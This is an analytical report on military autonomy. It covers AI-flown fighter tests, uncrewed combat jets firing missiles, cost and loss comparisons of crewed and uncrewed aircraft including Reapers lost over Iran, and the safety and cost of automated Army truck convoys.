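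In US tests of the X-62A, AI agents had to find the target, a task AlphaDogfight had skipped. They used an infrared sensor pod to make 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, 2026). The target was a T-38, a crewed training jet (Ryan, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, 2026). An infrared sensor detects an aircraft's heat and emits no signal, so it doesn't alert the enemy and radar jamming doesn't affect it. However, it measures a target's direction much better than its distance, and cloud can block it. Safety pilots still fly in the X-62A, and engineers plan to fit a better radar, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

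The X-62A is a single experimental aircraft, so the Air Force and DARPA have converted several ordinary F-16s to test more agents at once, under a programme called VENOM. By July 2026 an agent was flying one of them. The pilot can change between human and AI control by flipping a switch (DARPA, 2026). In the next phase, several aircraft will fight together beyond visual range.

All these flights had a pilot aboard, so none tested what an AI could do with an aircraft that makes turns too hard for a human to withstand. They are evidence about the software, which an air force could also use to help pilots in crewed fighters, one of the uses Saab offers it for.

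### Live missiles from uncrewed jets

Uncrewed jets have begun to fire real missiles, though people are more closely involved in the attack than the word "autonomous" might suggest. In each test so far, the testers supplied the target, so they had effectively chosen it before take-off.

Boeing, which builds Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, says the uncrewed jet destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120 missile while working with two crewed aircraft. A Super Hornet fighter tracked the drone and passed the data on, the MQ-28 moved into position, and an operator aboard an E-7A early-warning aircraft authorised it to fire.

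Turkey's Kizilelma tracked a jet-powered target drone with its own radar and shot it down with a radar-guided missile, so it did more of the sensing than the MQ-28 had. It is less clear how much of the firing sequence its operators on the ground left to the aircraft.

The American shots had no physical target. The Fury fired at a simulated aircraft on an operator's order. The Vengeance fired its first AIM-120 in November over the China Lake range in California, according to D'Urso's *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (2026). Its target was also digital, as Stassis (2026) reported for Military Times. The Vengeance was the first CCA to fire a missile from an internal weapons bay, which neither the Turkish nor the Australian jet had done.

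A human operator almost certainly authorised the November shot. The Air Force's rule for the programme leaves that decision to an operator. The Air Force also said, in an announcement Rogoway quotes, that it had used earlier flights with inert missiles to check that the aircraft carried out "operator commands" precisely. Neither statement describes the exchange between operator and aircraft on the day.

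Testers can use a digital target to check whether the missile leaves the bay safely and whether the aircraft passes it the right data, but not whether the aircraft would have found a real opponent. The Turkish and Australian shots hit physical drones, but in airspace that the testers controlled, and everyone knew which drone was the target.

### From a dogfight to a war

Software should do well in combat beyond visual range, because much of it is geometry. A pilot has to judge how far each missile can reach at a given speed and height, when to shoot, and when to turn away so that the enemy's missile runs out of energy. A computer can make these calculations for several opponents at once and doesn't get frightened.

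Unlike a chess player, a fighter pilot can't always see every opponent or tell which side an aircraft is on. A faint radar contact could be an enemy, a friend or an airliner. Friendly military aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio challenge, but the lack of a reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile, because the equipment may have failed or the aircraft may be civilian. In the Centaur trials and the X-62A intercepts, the agents didn't have to identify the other aircraft. They had to reach a good firing position against one that the testers had already labelled as the opponent.

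People also get identification wrong. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people, even though an American early-warning aircraft was on duty. So an AI wouldn't have to be perfect to identify aircraft better than a pilot. But a 5–0 score in a gunfight with exact data doesn't show whether it would, because neither side had to identify anything.

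An enemy can also use jamming to hide behind radio noise or fill a radar screen with false targets, and will look for tricks that the agent never met in training. Self-play does not guarantee that the agent can handle them. In 2022 researchers trained a program that regularly beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, using odd tactics that human players could learn to copy. KataGo had not discovered the weakness in millions of games against itself. Turning off Centaur's command data was a useful start, but a missing data feed is easier to handle than a subtly false one.

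Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the DARPA programme manager in charge of the work, was also cautious. He said that AI had "tremendous potential" to help people manage combat beyond visual range, but that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI" in the confusion of war.

Some of those questions matter less if a person keeps the decision to fire. Under DARPA's division of labour, a CCA with a good AI pilot could fly to the right place, avoid missiles and wait for an order, while somebody else identified the target. If the enemy jams the data link, the aircraft can still fly well enough to survive and come home, but it has to hold its fire unless its commanders have already allowed it to choose targets alone. An air force that insists on a human decision for every attack should therefore expect its uncrewed fighters to lose much of their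 value under heavy jamming, even if they dogfight well.

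## Cost, numbers and acceptable losses

An uncrewed jet that is worse in combat than a crewed one could be the better purchase if it is cheap enough. Modern fighters are so expensive that air forces can afford only a few, and commanders hesitate to risk them. If an uncrewed aircraft costs a third as much, the same money buys three, and the enemy has more targets to find and shoot at. According to the Congressional Research Service, General Kenneth Wilsbach, now the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2023 that an adversary would have to worry about whether each uncrewed aircraft was worth a missile.

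The argument for accepting losses of uncrewed combat aircraft assumes that each aircraft is still cheap with sensors and weapons aboard, that it achieves enough before it is shot down, and that a factory can build a replacement in time to matter.

### Prices of aircraft and pilots

The Air Force keeps the price of a CCA secret. When it ordered at least 150 of them in June 2026, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages its fighter purchases, said only that the price met or beat the goal of a third of an F-35's. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* puts that goal at under about $30 million per aircraft. Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026) gives an outside estimate of $4.5 billion for 150 aircraft, which is also $30 million each, but that estimate is based on the Air Force's original target, so it doesn't confirm the price.

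The Air Force asked for $996.5 million to buy CCAs in 2027. That would buy about 40 if each cost just under $25 million, according to *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. An analyst told DefenseScoop (2026) to expect about 30, or $33 million each, because the first aircraft off a production line usually cost the most.

For the same year, the Air Force requested $5.4 billion for 38 F-35s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026). That is about $142 million each, well above the $90 million implied by Helfrich's comparison. The difference is probably because a budget request also pays for spare parts and support equipment. A CCA costs between a fifth and a third as much as an F-35, depending on the figure used.

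Some uncrewed jets are far cheaper than crewed fighters. *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Valkyrie, made by the American company Kratos, costs $6 million to $8 million without certain mission systems.

Fighter pilots are expensive too. In 2019 RAND put the cost of training one at from $5.6 million for the F-16 to $10.9 million for the F-22. By some estimates that CSIS cites, training a drone pilot costs 95 percent less than training a pilot for crewed aircraft. Fighter pilots also have to keep flying to stay proficient, and Cantwell, the retired general, told Task & Purpose that an hour in a fighter costs between $5,000 and $40,000. At $20,000 an hour, 150 flying hours a year cost $3 million per pilot. The Air Force expects to do most CCA training in simulators, so the aircraft could stay on the ground for much of their lives.

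### The cost of delivering a weapon

Price per aircraft is a poor guide if one aircraft carries twice as many missiles as the other. A better measure is

cost per weapon delivered = (*p* × *P* + *O*) ÷ *w*,

where *p* is the chance of losing the aircraft on one sortie (a single flight), *P* is its price, *O* is the operating cost of the sortie and *w* is the number of weapons it delivers. Multiplying *p* by *P* gives the average value of aircraft lost per sortie.

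All the inputs below are assumptions chosen to be plausible and easy to follow. The crewed fighter costs $90 million, delivers four missiles and costs $120,000 to fly for three hours. The CCA costs $30 million, delivers two missiles and costs $30,000 to fly for the same time. In the last row, a simpler aircraft costing $10 million replaces the CCA.

| Aircraft | Chance of loss per sortie | Weapons delivered | Cost per weapon |
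|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed fighter | 1% | 4 | $255,000 |
| CCA | 1% | 2 | $165,000 |
| CCA with one missile | 1% | 1 | $330,000 |
| CCA at higher risk | 2% | 2 | $315,000 |
| $10 million aircraft at higher risk | 2% | 2 | $115,000 |

The CCA's price is two-thirds lower than the fighter's, but it carries half as many missiles, so at equal loss rates it delivers each missile for about a third less. If the fighter's losses stay at 1 percent of sorties, the CCA becomes the more expensive way to deliver a missile once the enemy shoots it down on more than 1.6 percent of its sorties. For the $10 million aircraft, that threshold is 4.8 percent.

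These savings are modest next to the price of the missile itself, which is about $1 million for an AIM-120. The table also leaves out the cost of losing the pilot. If every lost fighter also cost the air force a pilot whose training was worth $10.9 million, the fighter's cost per weapon would rise from $255,000 to about $282,000. Rescues could add more. If one loss in ten led to a rescue in which $250 million of aircraft were destroyed, roughly the amount lost in the Iran rescue, the cost per weapon would rise by another $62,500. These figures don't include the value of the pilot's life, which shouldn't be part of a cost-per-weapon calculation.

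A more serious problem is that the comparison treats the two aircraft as alternatives, but the Air Force plans to fly them together. If one fighter and two CCAs carry eight missiles between them, and each aircraft has a 1 percent chance of loss, the group delivers its missiles for $210,000 each. If the CCAs fly in front and draw fire, so that their risk doubles to 2 percent and the fighter's halves to 0.5 percent, the cost rises to about $229,000. That is still less than for fighters alone, and the pilot's aircraft is half as likely to be lost. A CCA that looks like a bad purchase by itself can therefore be worth buying if it protects the fighter, though it is not known whether it would protect it that well.

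### The Congressional Budget Office's comparison

The most careful public comparison of crewed and uncrewed costs is *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a 2021 study of surveillance aircraft by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress. It compared three types of drone with six types of crewed aircraft. The drones flew about twice as many hours a year because their sorties were much longer, but the military lost them at a considerably higher rate.

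CBO then closely compared the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large high-altitude drone, with the P-8, a Navy patrol plane based on an airliner. Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* quotes the main figures.

| | RQ-4 (uncrewed) | P-8 (crewed) |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $239 million | $307 million |
| Flying hours per aircraft per year | 945 | 589 (projected) |
| Recurring cost per flying hour | $18,700 | $29,900 |
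| Life-cycle cost per flying hour | $35,200 | $42,300 |
| Aircraft destroyed per million flying hours | 23 | None lost |

Recurring costs, such as fuel, maintenance and crews, were 38 percent lower for the drone. Once CBO added the cost of buying the aircraft, the difference shrank to 17 percent. The drone was also cheaper to buy, but CBO expected each RQ-4 to have a shorter life, so its price was spread over fewer hours. Subtracting recurring from life-cycle cost leaves about $16,500 of purchase price per hour for the RQ-4 and $12,400 for the P-8, which implies a life of roughly 14,500 flight hours for an RQ-4 and nearly 25,000 for a P-8.

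The Air Force lost RQ-4s at a rate of 23 per million flight hours. Counting each aircraft at its purchase price, that is an average loss of about $5,500 per flight hour.

The comparison is rough because the P-8 does a different job, hunting submarines, and can carry far more equipment. The P-8 was also fairly new, and aircraft usually cost more to maintain as they age, so the 17 percent may understate the drone's advantage. CBO noted that drones suit very long or dangerous missions, but that in some situations having people on board makes a mission more valuable.

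Since 2021 the Air Force has retired most of its RQ-4s from surveillance work, which fits CBO's expectation of a short life. The 17 percent is a weak guide to buying CCAs for two other reasons. The first American CCAs should fly little in peacetime, so they will save money by flying less, whereas the RQ-4 saved money by spreading its price over many flying hours. Enemies have also begun to shoot down American drones in numbers much larger than the RQ-4's losses.

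### Reapers over Yemen and Iran

In spring 2025 the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, shot down seven US Reaper drones in less than six weeks. Baldor (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the drones were worth more than $200 million in total and that their loss was the most dramatic cost to the Pentagon of the campaign against the Houthis. By June 2026 the Houthis had brought down 17 US drones over nine years, according to The Washington Times (2026).

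The United States lost far more Reapers in the war with Iran. The count rose from at least 16 in April to nearly 30 by late May and at least 45 by August. That was about a quarter of the roughly 185 that the Air Force and Marine Corps had owned before the war, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026). Iran shot down some and hit others on the ground, and some crashed after their operators lost the link.

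The total cost depends on the price used for each Reaper. The Air Force paid about $16 million each for the last ones it bought, but officials now give a range of $30 million to $50 million, depending on sensors and weapons. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026) values one that crashed in August 2025 at $23.6 million. Forty-five Reapers would be worth $720 million at the old price and $1.35 billion at the bottom of the newer range. The higher figure is less than 4 percent of the $37.5 billion that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth expected the war to cost by the end of September.

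The Air Force got a great deal of use out of its Reapers for that money. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief*, Wilsbach calls the Reaper perhaps the "most valuable player" of the war and says no other aircraft came close to it in the number of strikes. He was answering a question in Congress about future drones and had no obvious reason to overpraise the Reaper, since he is a fighter pilot and his service had been trying to retire it.

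Enemy fire destroyed far fewer crewed aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists four F-15Es and one A-10 among the aircraft destroyed, and three of the F-15Es were lost to friendly fire over Kuwait. But nobody outside the military knows how the risks compared. Cantwell pointed out that Reapers may have spent much more time than crewed aircraft within range of Iranian missiles, and that any aircraft circling in search of a mobile launcher is very vulnerable.

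A very rough estimate of the Reaper's loss rate over Iran is nearly 3 percent per sortie, or 16 losses in about 580 sorties. About a dozen Reapers were over Iran at a time during the heaviest fighting. The estimate assumes that this went on for 40 days and that each sortie put a Reaper over Iran for 20 hours. At $30 million per aircraft, losses would average more than $800,000 per sortie. The flying itself would have cost perhaps $100,000, using CBO's older figure of roughly $5,000 an hour or less. At a loss rate of 3 percent per sortie, a fleet would shrink to half its size after 23 sorties per aircraft.

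The Air Force could afford the losses, but replacing the aircraft was harder. General Atomics had stopped making this version for the Air Force, and in May 2026 it had fewer than ten new or company-owned ones to sell. The Air Force began looking at retired Reapers, including some in its desert storage yard, and the company offers a larger successor for about $30 million. A Senate committee wants the Air Force to increase its inventory by 2028, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senators Want to Build Back MQ-9 Fleet by 2028*. The shortage began before the war. TWZ reports that the fleet shrank from 231 to 165 aircraft in the year before October 2025. It was down to 135 by May 2026.

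Whether a drone is "attritable" therefore depends on how quickly it can be replaced as well as on the aircraft itself. Commanders can accept losing a $30 million drone every day if a new one arrives every day. If no replacement is coming, each loss deprives another command of surveillance it was counting on, even if the price was low and nobody died.

The Air Force wants to replace the Reaper with about 500 cheaper aircraft. *USAF speed up Reaper replacement after heavy losses in Iran* (Novelly, 2026) reports a planned airframe cost of $10 million, with sensors and other systems costing extra. Air Force Times (2026) describes a smaller, simpler aircraft without the Reaper's excellent sensors and long range. But the sensors are much of what made the Reaper useful over Iran. It could find, follow and attack a target without help, which Cantwell says the first CCAs can't yet do. If the new drone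 needs a second aircraft to find its targets, its cost should include part of that aircraft's cost.

### Whether the aircraft stay cheap

Critics expect prices to rise as air forces ask for more, and there is some evidence for this. The Air Force research programme behind the Valkyrie aimed to build an aircraft for $3 million or less, and $6 million to $8 million is well above that, even allowing for inflation. Frank Kendall suggested $20 million for a CCA when he was Air Force Secretary. Defense Daily's *HASC CCA Proposal Would Require Significant Unit Cost Drop* reports that the House Armed Services Committee thought the price would have to be much lower to buy the numbers needed to deter China. The first production contracts came in below $30 million, so the Air Force has met its later goal but may have missed the earlier one. The next batch could include more stealth, which would raise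 the price again.

Development adds to the cost of each aircraft. The Air Force had spent almost $1.91 billion developing CCAs by April 2026 and wanted another $1.37 billion for 2027. The total comes to about $22 million per aircraft if divided among the first 150, nearly as much as the aircraft themselves, and a little over $3 million if divided among 1,000. The $22 million figure is too high because some of the money pays for later designs, but development spending may still make an otherwise cheap aircraft expensive if few are bought.

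Uncrewed aircraft also need plenty of people. According to CSIS's data for 2010 to 2017, the Air Force spent about as much on staff for each Reaper as for each F-22. Keeping one Reaper over a target day and night took ten pilots and ten sensor operators, plus three of each at the forward base. The cost per flying hour was low only because Reapers flew so much. Drones didn't replace crewed aircraft either. By 2015 the RQ-4 fleet was flying more than 32,000 hours a year, yet the U-2, a crewed spy plane with a similar job, was flying about as much as before because commanders asked for more surveillance. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, helped to pay for the study, so bias against drones probably doesn't explain these findings.

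A CCA should need fewer operators, but it still needs mechanics, fuel and storage. More than half the staff of a Reaper combat line are maintainers, and an uncrewed aircraft's engine still wears out. The Congressional Research Service has also raised the problem of storing and transporting hundreds of large drones, which the Air Force would have to solve before it could save money by keeping them in storage.

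Range is harder to judge. An aircraft that can't reach the fight from a safe base has to start from a dangerous one. The Air Force's figure for the CCA, more than 700 nautical miles, is no worse than that of an F-35. Anduril says its Fury flies significantly further than current crewed fighters, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril launches FQ-44 Fury serial production for U.S. Air Force*. Although this is a manufacturer's claim, it makes the simple objection that cheap drones have short range doubtful for this aircraft.

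Even so, 700 miles is not far in the western Pacific, where many of the bases within that distance of Taiwan are also within reach of Chinese missiles. A missile that lands on a row of parked CCAs destroys them before they have delivered anything, and the formula leaves out such losses because it counts only losses per sortie. Iran damaged five American tankers in one attack on a Saudi base and eight F-15s in another on a base in Jordan. Spreading CCAs among small airfields would make them harder to hit, but it would also require more mechanics, fuel trucks and guards.

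### How wargame players used them

Wargames give some idea of how commanders would use CCAs in a large war, though the organisations that run the games often have a stake in the results. The Air Force used its own games, along with other analysis, to prepare the fighter plan it sent to Congress in October 2025. In that plan, CCAs supplement crewed fighters rather than replace them. The Air Force buys both, and because part of the plan is in a classified annex, outsiders can't check how much this conclusion depends on the games.

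The Mitchell Institute, a think tank belonging to the Air & Space Forces Association, published the results of another war game in 2024. The association promotes American air power, and its corporate members include defence companies. Players planned an air campaign against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2030. They sent CCAs ahead of the crewed fighters to act as decoys, jam radars, look for targets and fire missiles, hoping to disrupt Chinese air defences and make them waste ammunition. They generally preferred larger numbers of cheaper aircraft to a few very capable ones.

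The players' choices are better evidence about tactics than about results, because the organisers had to assume what each CCA would cost and how well it would work. The choices do suggest that cost per weapon is too narrow a test, because it gives no credit to a decoy that never fires a missile but may have saved a fighter and its pilot.

The decoy's cost matters, though. A defender who destroys a $30 million CCA with a $3 million missile has made a good trade, unless that missile would otherwise have hit a crewed fighter. With a $3 million decoy, both sides would lose the same amount. The players' preference for cheap aircraft makes sense on those terms, and the same reasoning counts against adding stealth and better sensors to a CCA whose main purpose is to draw fire.

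## Automated truck convoys

In Iraq and Afghanistan, American forces moved much of their fuel, water and food by road, and insurgents learned the routes and buried bombs along them. Drivers could do little about bombs they couldn't see, but commanders had to keep sending trucks because troops needed the supplies. The idea of convoys with few or no drivers dates from the start of those wars, according to *Automating Army Convoys*, a review of a RAND study with the same title.

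Armour was the quicker remedy. *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology*, a page from Forterra, which sells self-driving systems, describes how the military spent billions on mine-resistant vehicles while it began slower work on leader-follower trucks. But mine-resistant vehicles burn much more fuel than the Humvees they replaced, so they put more fuel trucks on the road, a drawback that removing the crew avoids.

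How many people driverless trucks could save depends on how dangerous the convoys were. Two statistics dominate that discussion, and people often misquote both.

### One casualty for every 24 fuel convoys

*Sustain the Mission Project* (Eady, Siegel and colleagues, 2009), a study for the Army Environmental Policy Institute, estimated 0.042 casualties for every fuel convoy in Afghanistan in the 2007 fiscal year, or one for every 24 convoys. The study counted soldiers and civilians whom the enemy killed or wounded. The Army wanted the figure to compare investments that save fuel.

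The calculation was

casualties per convoy = (resupply casualties × fuel's share of the load) ÷ (fuel delivered ÷ fuel per convoy).

The Army recorded 75 resupply casualties in Afghanistan that year. Fuel made up about half of the volume convoys carried, so the study assigned half the casualties, rounded to 38, to fuel. Dividing 87.7 million gallons of fuel by 97,818 gallons per convoy gave 897 convoys, or 0.042 casualties per fuel convoy.

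Nobody had counted the convoys, so Eady and colleagues calculated how many would have been needed if each had 16 full fuel trucks, which gave 897. They took this pattern from Iraq because they had no Afghan equivalent. If real convoys carried half as much fuel, there were twice as many of them and the rate was one casualty per 48 convoys. The method also assumes that fuel trucks are no more attractive as targets than trucks carrying food.

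In April 2013 an Army official, Katherine Hammack, said that one in 46 convoys in Afghanistan suffered a casualty, according to *Army Sees Smart Energy as Mission Critical* (2013). That is about half the 2007 rate, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Hammack counted convoys with a casualty rather than individual casualties, and a single bomb can wound several people. Her figure was also not limited to fuel convoys.

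The danger varied a great deal between the two wars and from year to year. These are the resupply casualties that Eady and colleagues obtained from the Army:

| | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 531 | 994 | 618 | 452 | 263 |
| Afghanistan | 5 | 11 | 33 | 64 | 75 |

Iraq had far more casualties in 2007 but also far more convoys, so it had fewer casualties per fuel convoy, at 0.026. Water convoys had lower casualty rates than fuel convoys in both countries.

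Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas, a critic of Army plans to power bases with small nuclear reactors, argues that the danger later almost disappeared. He cites Pentagon data in which casualties per million gallons of fuel delivered fell from five in 2005 to nearly zero by 2013 (Defense News, 2021). His starting figure is hard to reconcile with the 2009 study, whose Afghan numbers for 2007 work out to only 0.43 casualties per million gallons, though the two sources probably count different things. A casualty rate from one year of one war is a poor forecast for another war, and the rate could be much higher against an enemy with drones and long-range missiles than it was in either country.

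### The 52 percent claim

In 2018 Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research, told Congress that the delivery of food, fuel and other supplies accounted for 52 percent of casualties, the South China Morning Post reported. Axios' *The Army steps up its pace on self-driving cars* (2019) stated that more than half of all battlefield casualties occur while soldiers are delivering supplies. The U.S. Army's *Autonomous transportation* cites Griffin for the same claim.

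An Army study of mobile nuclear power by Vitali, Lamothe and colleagues (2018) reports that about 18,700 of roughly 36,000 US casualties over nine years in Iraq and Afghanistan came from hostile attacks "during land transport missions". Its cited source is a 2015 RAND report on the fuel use and combat performance of armoured brigades. U.S. Army briefing slides give the period as October 2001 to December 2010 and add that fuel accounted for about 40 percent of land transport missions.

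"Land transport" could mean any journey by road, including moving troops or perhaps patrolling in vehicles. The casualty records suggest that the term covers much more than resupply. The table above adds up to 3,046 resupply casualties in five years, including the worst years in Iraq. If all 18,700 casualties came from resupply, more than 15,000 of them would have had to occur in the remaining four and a quarter years. That is about 3,700 a year, nearly four times as many as in 2004, the worst year in the table. The table leaves out the Marines, but adding them is very unlikely to close a gap that large.

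Eady and colleagues attributed 10 to 12 percent of Army casualties to resupply, and Hammack estimated 20 percent for Afghanistan. A tenth to a fifth is therefore a much safer estimate than a half. A tenth of 36,000 casualties is still 3,600 people killed or wounded. The 52 percent figure probably includes many soldiers whose patrol vehicles hit bombs, and driverless fuel trucks would not have protected them.

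These numbers all count enemy attacks, so they leave out ordinary road accidents. The Army article that repeats Griffin's claim also lists collisions and human error as significant risks to supply troops. If automated trucks crash less often than tired drivers do, they could prevent accident deaths as well.

### How one truck follows another

Engineers call this kind of driving platooning. *Truck Platooning* (2023), an article in the RUSI Journal, warns that the term covers many different technologies and defines it broadly as vehicles that travel together, "actively coordinated in formation". On motorways the trucks often drive close together to cut air resistance and save fuel. Military convoys usually need wider gaps so that one bomb can't hit two trucks.

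A leader-follower system starts with an ordinary truck and a kit that lets a computer work the steering, throttle and brakes. One Army kit added extra software, a second GPS receiver and a lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. With two GPS receivers at different points on the truck, the computer can tell which way the truck is facing as well as where it is.

The soldier in the lead truck drives normally. Several times a second, the truck radios its position, speed and direction, and whether it is braking. The followers store the positions as a trail and steer along it. If each truck aimed at the back of the one in front, it would cut the corners, and the last truck would cut them most. Staying on the trail also keeps the wheels on ground that the lead truck has already crossed, so a follower is less likely to set off a buried bomb the leader missed.

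Each follower also has to keep its distance. A common rule sets the desired gap at

d = d₀ + hv,

where *d₀* is the gap when the trucks are standing still, *v* is the follower's speed and *h* is a safety margin in seconds. With a standing gap of 10 metres and a margin of two seconds, trucks travelling at 35 miles per hour (15.6 metres per second) would stay about 41 metres apart. The follower measures the real gap with lidar or radar and adjusts its acceleration by a rule such as

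a = k₁(gap − d) + k₂(v_ahead − v).

The first part speeds the truck up when the gap is too wide and slows it when the gap is too narrow. The second part brakes the truck when it is catching up with the one ahead. Engineers choose *k₁* and *k₂* to make the response quick but not jerky.

The radio link makes braking safer because the lead truck can signal to all nine followers at once that it is slowing. If the link fails, each truck has to detect that the one in front is slowing. If that takes half a second per truck, the ninth follower would start to brake four and a half seconds after the leader, by which time it would have travelled 70 metres. The further back a truck is, the harder it would have to brake to make up for the delay.

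### Obstacles, dust and jamming

A driverless truck's lidar can detect an object in the road, but its software may not be able to tell a rock from a plastic bag. The cautious response is for the truck to stop, which also stops every truck behind it. The lead driver can steer the stopped truck around the object, but that takes time, and the trucks in front have to wait or leave the rest of the column behind.

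Shawn McKay, who led the 2020 RAND study, pointed out that developers had mainly tested automated driving on well-kept roads with standard markings and signs. An Army convoy could encounter unmarked roads, open country and herds of animals, possibly while under fire.

Lidar pulses bounce off dust, so the cloud behind a truck on a dirt road can register as a solid wall. Radar passes through dust but gives a coarser picture, so engineers combine the two and have the follower rely more on its breadcrumb trail when visibility is poor. A longer gap between trucks gives the dust time to settle but makes the truck ahead harder to track.

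If an enemy jams the GPS signal, a truck can still estimate its movement from its wheels and motion sensors, but the error grows as it drives. An error of 1 percent of the distance would put the truck 10 metres off after one kilometre, more than the width of most roads. A following truck can correct this error by measuring its position relative to the truck in front, as long as its sensors can detect that truck. If it loses the radio link, it can also continue on its own sensors, with the slower braking described above. If dust hides the truck in front while GPS and radio are jammed, the follower may be unable to keep following.

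An enemy might lead a truck off the road by sending it false positions instead of noise. RAND named cyberattack as one of the risks the Army should address with clear technical requirements.

Stopping can be the most dangerous thing a truck does on a road where an ambush is possible, although designers of civilian vehicles usually treat it as the safe choice when the software cannot determine what to do.

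### Three convoys and 1,000 trips

RAND compared three kinds of automated convoy with the Army's current practice. In a *minimally manned* convoy, every following truck keeps one soldier in the driver's seat to watch the road and the system, which puts 28 percent fewer soldiers at risk. A *partially unmanned* convoy has soldiers only in the lead truck and puts 37 percent fewer at risk. A *fully autonomous* convoy has no one in its trucks and puts 78 percent fewer at risk.

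The minimally manned convoy achieves about three-quarters of the partially unmanned convoy's reduction, even though every truck still has someone in the cab. Soldiers remain at risk even when every truck drives itself.

The convoy that Eady and colleagues modeled helps explain why. It had 16 supply trucks, each with a gunman, and four gun trucks carrying four soldiers each. If each supply truck also had one driver, the convoy carried 48 people. Removing the gunmen from the supply trucks leaves 32 people, a third fewer. Removing the drivers too leaves the 16 in the gun trucks, a third of the original number. RAND's percentages differ because it studied different convoys, but the pattern is the same. Many of the people at risk are the second person in a cab, and the guards have to travel whether or not the trucks have drivers.

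To turn RAND's percentages into casualties, take 1,000 fuel convoys at the Afghan rate of 0.042, which gives 42 casualties. If casualties fall in proportion to the number of soldiers exposed, the results are:

| Convoy | Soldiers at risk | Casualties in 1,000 convoys | Rise in risk per soldier that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 100% | 42 | – |
| Minimally manned | 72% | 30 | 39% |
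| Partially unmanned | 63% | 26 | 59% |
| Fully autonomous | 22% | 9 | 355% |

The example combines a figure that includes civilians (0.042) with RAND percentages that cover only soldiers. The difference matters because automation would also spare civilian drivers. In the 2009 study's Iraq scenario, civilian contractors drove all the fuel trucks on the first stretch from Kuwait and half of them on the next two.

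A bigger weakness is the assumption of proportion, which treats every seat in the convoy as equally dangerous and supposes that automation doesn't change the danger of the seats that remain. Neither is likely to be true. A bomb that goes off under the first vehicle to cross it will hit the lead truck, which still has a crew. An attacker who detonates a bomb by hand can let the empty trucks pass and wait for a crewed one. But the Army can give the few remaining soldiers its best armour, which it could never afford to put on every truck.

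### The cost of a halted truck

McKay worried most that a truck would meet something it couldn't handle. If one vehicle halts, he said, the whole convoy becomes vulnerable. A soldier in the driver's seat can take the wheel and drive on, so the halt may last a few seconds. If nobody is aboard, someone has to take over remotely or walk back to the truck along a road that may have bombs beside it.

To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose a partially unmanned convoy of one lead truck and 15 followers makes a three-hour trip at 35 miles per hour. Each halt lasts half an hour, and a halted convoy is five times as dangerous per hour as a moving one. The speed comes from the 2009 study, and the other numbers are invented for this example.

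One such halt adds as much risk as two and a half hours of driving, which raises the danger of the trip by 83 percent. The break-even point in the table is 59 percent, so one halt more than cancels the benefit on that trip. Averaged over many trips, the benefit disappears at about 0.7 extra halts per trip. The 15 followers drive a combined 1,575 miles per trip, so the software would have to average more than about 2,200 miles between halts for the convoy to be safer than a crewed one.

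This standard is not demanding for software on a good highway, but it is harder to meet on dirt roads full of animals and dust. The calculation also treats halts as accidents, when an enemy could cause them. If a cardboard box in the road is enough to stop a follower, an ambusher can choose where the convoy stops.

The halt would be much less dangerous if the convoy left the truck behind. Soldiers can abandon an empty truck but not a wounded driver, and this may be the strongest military argument for taking the last person out. If the commander is willing to lose a truck and its load, everybody else can keep moving. Automating the truck helps much less if the commander always sends people back for it.

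RAND recommended that the Army start with the minimally manned convoy as a step toward the partially unmanned one. The reasoning seems sound on these numbers. If halts are common, a soldier in the driver's seat prevents most of the danger they cause. As the software improves and halts become rarer, the soldier has less to do and the case for leaving the seat empty gets stronger. The Army could measure the improvement directly by counting how often soldiers in the follower trucks had to take over.

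### Guards, thieves and breakdowns

Some of the people in supply trucks are there to defend the convoy. In the 48-person convoy above, 32 people weren't driving supply trucks, and half of those were gunmen riding in them. Removing these 16 gunmen would leave half as many defenders for the same length of road. The Army could replace them with four more gun trucks, but these would carry 16 soldiers, bringing the total back to 48 if the supply truck drivers stayed. If only the lead truck kept a two-person crew, the extra gun trucks would raise the total from 18 to 34.

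Another option is to mount remotely operated guns on the driverless trucks. This keeps the defenders off the road, but it turns an unarmed supply vehicle into a weapon that needs a working data link and a person to decide when to shoot.

Drivers also get trucks out of ambushes. Crews train to keep driving through the danger and to push past a wreck if they must. A driverless truck following the leader would stop behind the first burning truck if it brakes for anything in its path. The soldier in the lead vehicle could order it to ignore the obstacle, but only if the link still worked and the soldier wasn't occupied with the attack.

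A truck with no crew is also easier to rob. The tankers in the 2009 study carried between 2,500 and 8,000 gallons, and thieves who could stop one and block its signal would face nobody inside. A lone driver can't fight off an armed gang but can often drive away or call for help. Locks, trackers and a remote engine cutoff would make theft harder, but they wouldn't stop someone from draining the tank on the spot or setting fire to the truck.

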